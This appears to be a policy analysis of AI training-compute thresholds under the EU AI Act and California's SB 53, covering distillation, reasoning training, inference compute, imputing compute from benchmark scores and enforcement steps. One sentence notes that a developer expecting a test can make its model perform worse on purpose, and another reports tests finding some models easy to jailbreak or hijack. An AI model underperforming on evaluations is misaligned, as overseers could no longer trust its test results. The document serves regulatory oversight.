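Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Regulators don't count experiments toward any model's total, so a company can use more compute to find a better method and then declare less compute for the model that uses it.

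### How regulators count reasoning training

Both the European and Californian rules count reinforcement learning, but they give every operation the same weight regardless of the stage of training. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens). Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the European threshold.

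Suppose the developer from the earlier example used all of its 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and then added reasoning training worth another 10%. The total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If Epoch AI's factor of ten applied, the model would perform like one with about 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training. If the reasoning training added 20% instead, as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. An official who receives a figure close to the threshold should therefore first ask whether it includes every stage of post-training.

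The Commission's one-third criterion for modified models leaves a wider gap. A company that repeated the R1-Zero training on DeepSeek's openly released base model would need only a fifth of the compute used to train the base model. It could raise the AIME score from 10% to 71% without meeting the criterion, even though the criterion is meant to detect such changes in capability.

### Distillation and synthetic data

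A developer can also move capability from a large model (the teacher) to a small one (the student) through distillation. In the form that takes the most compute, the teacher processes the student's training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student learns to match those probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that came next in the text. A developer can instead have the teacher generate text, such as worked solutions, and train the student on that.

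DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta later used the same approach near the frontier, distilling the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one named Behemoth. Companies like distilled models because they are faster and cheaper to run.

The compute behind such a student has three parts: the student's own training, the operations the teacher performs to produce the probabilities, and the teacher's original training. To see how much it matters which parts are counted, suppose a developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher for every token. Training the student takes 6 × P × D operations, and running the teacher takes 2 × P × D, where P is the teacher's larger parameter count.

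| What the official counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 2.9 × 10^24 | No |
| That and running the teacher | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Those and the teacher's training | 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Epoch AI says that regulators typically count only the student's training run, which would put this model far below the threshold. But the European Commission excludes only the teacher's own training, and its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the student's capabilities. On the most natural reading, the provider must count the operations used to run the teacher, so the total is 1.26 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Erben and colleagues would also count these operations.

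The result changes if the developer uses the teacher sparingly. If Llama 3.1 405B writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, that takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the student's total stays at about 3 × 10^24. The student may still gain a great deal, because a small set of good solutions can improve it more than a large amount of ordinary text. The Commission's rule therefore catches a developer who runs the teacher over everything but not one who chooses its examples carefully.

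Adding the teacher's training compute would close this gap but create worse problems. Training a one-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the official added Llama's 3.8 × 10^25, this weak model would count as one of the most advanced, and so would every other small student of the same teacher. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's compute into a student's capability, and many developers keep the teacher's figure secret. UltraFeedback, a public training dataset, contains answers from 17 models, many with undisclosed compute.

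Leaving out the teacher's compute is therefore the better accounting rule, but it makes a distilled model's compute total poor evidence of what the model can do. An official would learn more if the provider named the teacher and reported the teacher's compute separately.

Some cases don't fit either approach neatly. Meta "codistilled" Maverick, a Llama 4 model, meaning it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. The Commission's exclusion doesn't distinguish between finished and unfinished teachers. Erben and colleagues exclude a finished teacher's training compute and count both models' compute when each depends on the other, but Behemoth was unfinished and didn't depend on Maverick.

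Generating synthetic data usually takes less compute than running a teacher over the whole training set, but it can still matter near a threshold. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relies heavily on synthetic data, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. At that proportion, any run above 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP once the provider counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission applies this broad count only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters.

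Developers now use models to generate more than text. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, used them to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to filter data or add intermediate steps to existing mathematics problems. Epoch AI doubts that current rules for counting compute capture this work properly. A provider could reasonably claim that filtering is data preparation, while an official could reply that it improved the model.

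Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which is especially useful when no simple program can check the answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a reward model. It doesn't list the compute used to run one among its exclusions, so the general rule seems to include it. A developer could therefore improve its model by training a much better reward model and add only the compute used to run it to the declared total.

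### What a finished model gains from a larger budget

A developer or user can raise a finished model's performance without changing its parameters. The model can write out more intermediate steps, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. It can also search through possible next steps, as AlphaGo Zero does with moves in Go. Ord reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Under the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it, although both have the same parameters.

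Ord first argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect on regulation depends on when developers use this inference compute (the operations performed to run a model). Inference compute used during training, for example to generate better training material, can count toward the model's total, but what developers or their customers use after release doesn't count toward any compute threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers only to activities before deployment, and Erben and colleagues consider later use outside the purpose of a threshold aimed at developers.

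Extra inference compute can add enough capability to matter. Ord cites research from 2023 which found that using ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using three to ten times the pre-training compute. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. In that example, each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 5.6-fold increase in training compute, which is within the range. At the bottom of the range, the same increase in inference compute would make the model perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

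Ord's example may be too optimistic for most tasks, because performance often stops improving after inference compute has risen by a few orders of magnitude. Developers have been raising that limit, but this takes substantial research. Extra inference compute helps most on tasks that need methodical reasoning, take people a long time, or have solutions that a program can check. It should therefore help more with finding software flaws than with planning laboratory work, because an attacker can test an exploit immediately, while an experiment may take weeks.

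Someone who needs only a few answers can use a large amount of compute on each. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one question would take 8 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 working at 10% of its peak speed can perform in a little over two hours. Doing the same for ten million questions would take 8 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as a training run at the European threshold. Ord concludes that heavy use of inference compute would make it harder to offer a capability to everyone but could still help a person who wants a few dangerous answers.

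The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess the most advanced models. That helps with models the Commission already treats as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a model below the compute threshold should be treated that way too.

### Tools and the software around a model

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, can matter as much as the budget. It controls which tools the model can use, what information the model receives at each step and what happens after an error. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general Claude model much more capable at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other tools. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them.

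In a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified with the better of two harnesses as with the other. Such a gap may not reflect inference compute alone, because harnesses can differ in the tools and information they provide as well as in how much work they let the model do.

Using the same simple harness for every company's models is better for comparing them, but a score from the best available harness is closer to what a well-equipped user could achieve. An official worried about danger needs the higher score from the best harness, and should ask which harness produced any result a developer sends her.

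Companies also build products from several models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding the models' compute together only if the developer trained them jointly. If a product sends a question to five separately trained models and a sixth chooses the best answer, the compute for each model is counted separately. All six could be below a threshold even if the product performed better than any single model above that threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this result because they expect such combinations to make better use of existing abilities without creating new ones. That would be hard to defend for a system that can complete tasks none of its models could complete alone.

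### Whether a large base model is still necessary

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that these methods only work on a model that is already good. If so, training compute still gives a lower bound, because no developer can reach the frontier without a large pre-training run.

Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI says that reasoning training depends on a strong base model, and Erben and colleagues conclude that small models lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects. Pre-training also still brings gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, which Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed as well as the trend predicted or slightly better. Its reputation as a disappointment may therefore owe more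 to how little a single tenfold increase in compute improves a model than to any failure of pre-training.

Developers of large models can use all the other methods too, so Ord expects the most capable models to remain among those with the most compute. He doesn't think regulators should abandon compute thresholds.

But this supports a claim about which models will lead, whereas a lower bound depends on how little compute is enough, and the evidence on that is much less favourable to thresholds. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, developers once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. These results are from one narrow benchmark,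 so they don't show that a tiny model can match a frontier model in general.

More recent research, also cited by Erben and colleagues, suggests that reasoning improves across a wider range of benchmarks at about 1.6 billion parameters. Even if this is a real minimum, it is far too low to support the legal thresholds. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 4% of the compute at the European threshold, even with an exceptionally large amount of training data.

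The minimum training compute for a given capability also falls quickly, so an official can't rely on last year's figure. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to become widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. Such a model could still have used a lot of training compute, because a small model can have a very long training run.

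Distillation also weakens the lower bound. Somebody may have had to use 10^26 FLOP before a capable student model could exist, even though the student's own developer truthfully declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A very small compute total can still justify some confidence that a model is weak. A company that trained a model from scratch with 10^21 FLOP, without a teacher model or synthetic data from a stronger model, almost certainly doesn't have a general model at the frontier. But the developer who declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP used more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek did for R1, so that figure gives an official no reason to expect a weak model.

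## Testing a declared figure against a model's performance

An official who doubts a declared training compute figure can test the model and estimate how much compute other developers needed to reach the same scores. This estimate is the model's imputed compute. If it is far above the declared figure, the developer may have understated its compute.

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators use this comparison to find models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They also suggest spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. The comparison requires no confidential technical information, so officials can run it on any model they have access to before they approach the developer.

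The proposal doesn't specify how well a model must perform to count as an outlier, or how many honest developers would come under suspicion. Both depend on how accurate imputed compute is. The best evidence of its accuracy comes from researchers who have used the method on models whose developers disclose little.

### How Epoch AI imputes compute

In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It calculated many of the figures from parameter counts and the amount of training data, or from chips and training time. For several others, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developers had published too little for either method, so Epoch AI estimated the compute from benchmark scores.

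It first collected scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA for models whose training compute was known. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve relating score to compute, then used the curve to estimate the compute of a model with an undisclosed figure from that model's score. Its final estimate was the median across benchmarks, so one odd result couldn't change it much. This gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

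Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The undisclosed models were recent and probably efficient, so curves fitted to older, less efficient models would have overstated their compute.

To measure the error, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, refitted the curves and estimated the missing figures.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
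|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls them "fairly speculative" but useful. The true compute of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its estimated compute was above it, so an official who trusted the estimate would have wrongly suspected the developer.

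In a separate analysis of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models but kept those figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than the rest. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, also tells researchers to exclude imputed figures when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular. Regulators would face a similar problem if they fit their curves to understated declarations, because later understatements would then look normal. They should therefore use only models whose compute figures they have good reason to trust.

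Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when answering. It also did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and probably benefited from better methods. Instead, it judged from these models' performance and their developers' resources that they had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The method is therefore severely limited in 2026, when many of the strongest models are reasoning models.

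Outside estimates of the same model's training compute can also differ widely. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27, some 60 times more. McCandlish's remark that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute is another reason to exclude outside estimates from the reference data.

### Solving for compute

The calculation is easiest to follow if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and with time:

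score = a + b × log C + d × t

C is training compute, the logarithm is base ten, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The slope b is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and d is the number gained each year from better methods at constant compute. An official estimates a, b and d from models with known compute, then rearranges the formula:

log C = (score − a − d × t) / b

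Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose models trained with 10^25 FLOP scored 50% on the reference date, and a new model scores 56%. The extra 6 points correspond to half a power of ten, or a factor of about 3.2, so the new model's imputed compute is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it was released on that date.

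If the model came out a year later, the official has to adjust the estimate for better methods. The model's estimated compute falls to about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and to 5.3 × 10^24 if it grows sixfold. Whether the estimate is above or below the European threshold therefore depends on the yearly gain the official assumes.

Because the formula divides the score by b, it also divides any error in the score by b:

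error in log C = score error / b

If scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a score error of 3 points changes imputed compute by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 12 points changes it tenfold. The score error here is the distance between a model's score and the fitted line, including both noise in the test and real differences in developers' methods. The residual spread is therefore the typical distance of scores from the line, divided by b.

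A steeper slope reduces the error only if the scores don't also become more scattered. Denain found a slope of about 17 points on MATH Level 5, but the scores were much more scattered than on GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, so the benchmark can't show whether a weak model used 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP.

The straight line also fails near the top of the scale, where an S-curve flattens. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 47% instead of 50% lowers the compute inferred from its score by a factor of 1.4, while one that scores 92% instead of 95% lowers it by a factor of more than four. Officials therefore need benchmarks that are moderately difficult for the model.

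An error in the slope matters more the further a model's score is from the reference models' scores. If a new model scores 73% where reference models score 50%, a slope of 0.79 implies that it used 18 times as much compute as they did. The slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger models implies more than 130 times as much.

Using a capability index doesn't avoid these problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues use their own formula in the same way, solving it to estimate compute from a model's index score. With their average slope, an error of 0.1 in that score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8.

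An earlier version of the method, by Ruan and colleagues, measured a model's capability in "Llama-2 FLOPs", the number of operations a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Imputed compute is likewise the amount the reference developers would have needed. It equals the true amount only if the model's developer was exactly as efficient as they were.

### How much suspicion a gap justifies

Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the official imputes 3 × 10^25, six times as much. Suppose also that 5% of developers understate their compute tenfold, the rest report it correctly, and the errors in imputed compute follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

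If the developer was honest, the imputed figure is six times too high, an error of 0.78 powers of ten. If the developer understated tenfold, the true figure is 5 × 10^25, and the imputed figure is only 0.22 powers of ten too low. The relative likelihood of an error of x is

e^(−x² / 2σ²)

where σ is the residual spread. With a spread of 0.5, this gives 0.298 for an honest developer and 0.906 for one that understated. The official's result is therefore about three times as likely if the developer understated.

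However, of 1,000 developers, only 50 understate and 950 are honest. Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying each likelihood by the number of developers in that group. This gives 50 × 0.906 = 45 for those who understate and 950 × 0.298 = 283 for those who are honest, so the probability of understatement is 45 / (45 + 283), or about 14%.

| Residual spread | Likelihood if honest | Likelihood if understated tenfold | Ratio | Probability of understatement |
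|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.761 | 22 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.857 | 5.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.906 | 3.0 | 14% |
| 0.63 | 0.466 | 0.940 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.623 | 0.962 | 1.5 | 8% |

The published evidence supports a spread between 0.4 and 0.8. Epoch AI's average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to about 0.4, but Epoch AI tested only a few models and chose reference models of similar efficiency. Mertens and colleagues' results imply a spread of 0.63 on a single benchmark, after allowing for the developer and release period. An official who can't allow for the developer would face a spread of nearly 0.8, if the ten main developers in that study are typical. For a conventional model with results on many benchmarks, 0.5 seems a reasonable working figure. Both studies left out reasoning models, and nobody has published a comparable figure for them.

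A spread of 0.3 is too optimistic. It is close to the precision Epoch AI requires for its "Confident" grade, which means a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. Epoch AI gives that grade to figures that developers report directly or that researchers can calculate with little guesswork.

With a realistic spread, a sixfold gap means there is an 8% to 23% probability that the developer understated its training compute. An official who accused every developer in this position would be wrong more than three times out of four. But the probability is higher than the initial 5%, so the gap can justify some inexpensive further checks.

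The initial 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many developers understate their compute. With a spread of 0.5, the same gap gives a 3% probability of understatement if one developer in a hundred understates tenfold, and 43% if one in five does.

The check is almost useless against small understatements. Suppose the developer who declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.1 × 10^25. Even if the official estimated from the model's performance that training took six times the declared amount, an initial 5% suspicion that the higher figure is true would rise only to about 6%, because such a large estimate would be nearly as surprising under either figure.

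A regulator that screens every model also has to decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation. With a spread of 0.5 and the same 1,000 developers, a sixfold trigger would flag 34 of the 50 that understated their compute and 57 honest ones. A tenfold trigger would flag 25 of the 50 and 22 honest ones. If the spread is 0.8, the tenfold trigger still flags 25 of the 50, but also about 100 honest developers. A regulator with cheap follow-up tests can use the lower trigger, while one that goes straight to a formal investigation should probably use the higher one.

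### Honest reasons for an unusually good score

Some developers use compute much more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. An official who used small developers as the reference would therefore overestimate the compute used to train a typical Microsoft model by a factor of about 60.

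Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models among a developer's advantages, so distillation may explain some of these differences. An official should find out whether a model was distilled from another model before treating it as an outlier.

Post-training can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that it can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The sixfold gap in the example is near the bottom of that range, so better post-training alone could explain it if the reference models had received little post-training.

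A model's training data may also include the benchmark questions. Suppose a model would normally score 50%, but a tenth of the questions and their answers were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 55%, which on GPQA Diamond raises its imputed compute by a factor of 2.6. Questions can get into training data by accident, because people post them online and developers train on text from the internet. Taking the median of many benchmarks protects against one leaked test, but not if most of them have leaked.

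A large inference budget can also raise the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores on at least some benchmarks changed when a model could submit several answers or receive feedback after submitting one. They also changed with how testers divided the compute between longer reasoning and parallel attempts. Newer models often do better than older ones only when the budget is large. An official who compares a new model's score from a large budget with older models' scores from small budgets will therefore mistake some of the effect of inference compute for an effect of training compute. The paper recommends comparing models under the same protocol and across the same wide range of budgets.

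Even ordinary differences in test settings can matter this much. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings, though it couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a 10-point difference changes imputed compute by a factor of 6.8, which is larger than the whole gap in the example.

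### Why low scores don't clear a model

A low imputed figure is weak evidence that a developer used little compute. The developer may have trained the model inefficiently, on poor data or for skills that the benchmarks don't measure. The tester may have used a small inference budget or unsuitable software around the model. A developer that expects a test can also make its model perform worse on purpose.

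Unintentional inefficiency in training is enough to hide many large runs. With a residual spread of 0.5, about one model in six has a compute figure, imputed from its performance, that is less than a third of the true amount. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, could appear to have used only about 6 × 10^24. If it also declared 6 × 10^24, the model's scores would seem to confirm the false figure.

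Regulators who investigate only outliers will miss inefficient developers that understate their compute. To find these developers, regulators would also have to examine some models with unremarkable scores, perhaps chosen at random, and use evidence other than performance.

### What to check after finding an outlier

The official should first repeat the tests on unpublished tasks, with fixed settings and several inference budgets. She also has to test the reference models on these tasks, since old curves don't apply to a new benchmark. If the model's advantage disappears, leaked questions or generous test settings probably caused the original advantage. In the example, a score 10 points lower on a test with the same slope as GPQA Diamond would reduce the imputed compute from 3 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^24, slightly below the declared figure. If the advantage remains, efficient methods, distillation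 or an understated declaration could still explain it, because retesting removes only error that comes from the test.

The official can next check hardware records, which measure chip use and don't depend on how good the model is. H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 20% to 60% utilisation would need 2.3 to 6.9 million chip-hours for the declared 5 × 10^24 operations, and 23 to 69 million for ten times as many. These ranges are far apart, so reliable records could settle a suspected tenfold understatement even if the official knew little about utilisation.

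A smaller discrepancy might have an innocent explanation. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so the hardware may perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a run that the developer reports as 10^25 FLOP. Other projects may also account for some of a developer's high chip use, and one cloud company's records don't rule out training elsewhere.

Ideally, the official would get these records before questioning the developer, who could otherwise prepare answers to fit them. Because the legal authority to demand the records from cloud companies is unclear, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request them as proof of compliance. An honest developer could then quickly show that it had complied, but any developer that requested the records would see them before being questioned.

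The official can then request documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and any other information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. She should ask for the parameter and token counts for each stage of training, the chips used, the training dates, and details of any teacher models or synthetic data.

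These documents could show that distillation or unusually good post-training explains the model's performance, or that the developer left out a stage of training that it should have counted. The documents may be inaccurate, so the official still has to compare them with the hardware records. However, the Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that repeats a false figure in its answer takes an additional risk. A provider covered by the exemption for open models may have few documents to hand over.

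If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model under Article 92. An evaluation would show what the model can do, which matters for its classification, but the same uncertainty would remain about how much compute was used to train it.

Interviews with staff are most useful at the end, when the official has specific gaps to ask about. Engineers could explain whether a run in the logs was an abandoned experiment or an early stage of the released model. They might also reveal that part of the training took place on another company's chips, or that a manager knew the declared figure was wrong. Their answers could help establish whether the understatement was deliberate, which no benchmark can show. But few people will remember an exact operation count, so the official would still need records to work out how much compute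 was used.

Mondaq describes Article 91 of the AI Act as a power to obtain documents and information, so interviewing the company's employees may require its cooperation. Some employees may come forward without it. Erben and colleagues note that Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Use by regulators so far

No regulator appears to have announced that it used imputed compute to challenge a declared figure. In the EU, the AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August.

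Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Mondaq doesn't mention any question about training compute. Officials could still be comparing scores with declared figures privately, since they can test a publicly available model without the developer's help.

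## Deciding which models a rule covers when compute misleads

A regulator can have an accurate compute figure and still put a model in the wrong category. A false positive is a model above the compute threshold that can't do anything the regulator is worried about, so its developer pays for tests and reports that don't make anyone safer. A false negative is a model below the threshold that can do something dangerous, so the law doesn't require anyone to test it even though it should be tested. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

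Real examples of both errors are debatable. Erben and colleagues think that the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives an example of the opposite error under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's latest models were below that threshold, yet tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking and jailbreaking make a model act against its instructions or its safety training. The tests measured how easily someone could misuse the models, but a regulator would also need to know how much harm the models could do.

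### What moving the threshold changes

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 120 trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 with 3 × 10^25 and 20 with 3 × 10^26. The regulator wants to examine every model at least as capable as a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP, because it considers that level of capability dangerous. Suppose also that efficiency varies between models with a residual spread of 0.63 powers of ten, as Mertens and colleagues' results imply.

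About one in five models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP reach the dangerous level, because their training was at least 3.3 times as efficient as usual. About 78% of the largest models reach it, and fewer than 1% of the smallest. In total, 29 models are dangerous, and how many of them the regulator finds depends on the threshold.

| Models the regulator examines | Number examined | Dangerous models found | Harmless models examined | Dangerous models missed |
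|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 29 | 171 | 0 |
| Those above 10^25 FLOP | 80 | 28 | 52 | 1 |
| Those above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 16 | 4 | 13 |

A threshold of 10^25 spares the regulator 120 examinations but misses one dangerous model. Raising the threshold to 10^26 spares it another 60 but misses 12 more dangerous models, one for every five examinations avoided. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much an examination costs and how much harm a missed model could do. Neither can be determined from compute, so two regulators could accept every number in the table and still choose different thresholds.

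If the threshold stays fixed while methods improve, the regulator misses more dangerous models each year. Suppose efficiency triples and developers train the same 200 models again a year later. Reaching the dangerous level then takes only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 threshold misses about 6 dangerous models and the 10^26 threshold misses about 34.

These counts are invented, but the real number of models above 10^25 FLOP is already large for a regulator that has to examine each one closely. Epoch AI lists 33, some based on rough estimates, whereas Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Raising the threshold tenfold would shorten the list only for a while, because training compute grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and at that rate it rises tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

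### Correcting the classification of a single model

European law lets a provider rebut a false positive under Article 52(2) and lets the Commission correct a false negative by designating the model. A rebuttal procedure works well if nearly every model above the threshold belongs there. In the example, 52 of the 80 models above 10^25 FLOP are harmless, so almost two-thirds of the providers would have grounds to claim an exception. The regulator would save little work, since it has to examine a model to judge whether the claim is true.

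The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include benchmark results and the model's reach, but officials don't yet have settled methods for applying them. The Joint Research Centre commissioned separate studies on how to identify high-impact capabilities and how to treat reach, and the series editors acknowledge that many of these problems "still lack a widely accepted solution".

Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate the models it misses. This is a good argument for tolerating a few false negatives, but a weaker one when there are many, because officials have to notice each model and build a case for it, usually after its release. With a 10^26 threshold and the 200 models above, they would have to find 13 dangerous models among 180.

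Neither remedy has much of a track record. The AI Office has so far gone no further than its first requests for information, which come well before any decision to designate a model.

SB 53 has no equivalent of designation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

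A developer below the threshold could still be subject to other laws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, suggests that courts could use training compute as one indication of whether a harm was foreseeable, even where no statute sets a threshold. This would matter only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

### Who may move the threshold

The same paper recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The EU has one in Article 51(3), which lets the Commission amend the threshold, though the threshold is still 10^25.

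Erben and colleagues propose that the enforcing authority review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much the newest models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The authority's limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society's adaptation to AI, since a once-dangerous model may pose less risk when defenders have their own AI tools. Measuring efficiency is expensive, so they ask whether authorities could fund their own ablation studies, which remove one method at a time and measure how much performance falls.

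They also describe a threshold that would move automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. But outsiders often don't know how large that run was. If GPT-4.5 were the largest model, the threshold would be 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the lower of the two outside estimates and 4 × 10^26 on the higher. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across frontier models instead, which would reduce the effect of one bad estimate. A developer would still find it hard to plan, because its duties would depend partly on what its competitors had trained.

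California's threshold is harder to change. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed it. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology will report annually, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can update them. The state has not yet used this process.

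Legislators have a reason to be wary of delegating this power, because a regulator that can correct a threshold quickly can also extend it quickly to companies that never expected to be covered. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early critic who accepted that the bill wouldn't end open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. If only legislators can change a threshold, companies have more certainty, but errors last longer.

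### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the authority could properly evaluate a manageable number of frontier models. In the example, the regulator would examine 20 models instead of 80, and four out of five would be worth examining.

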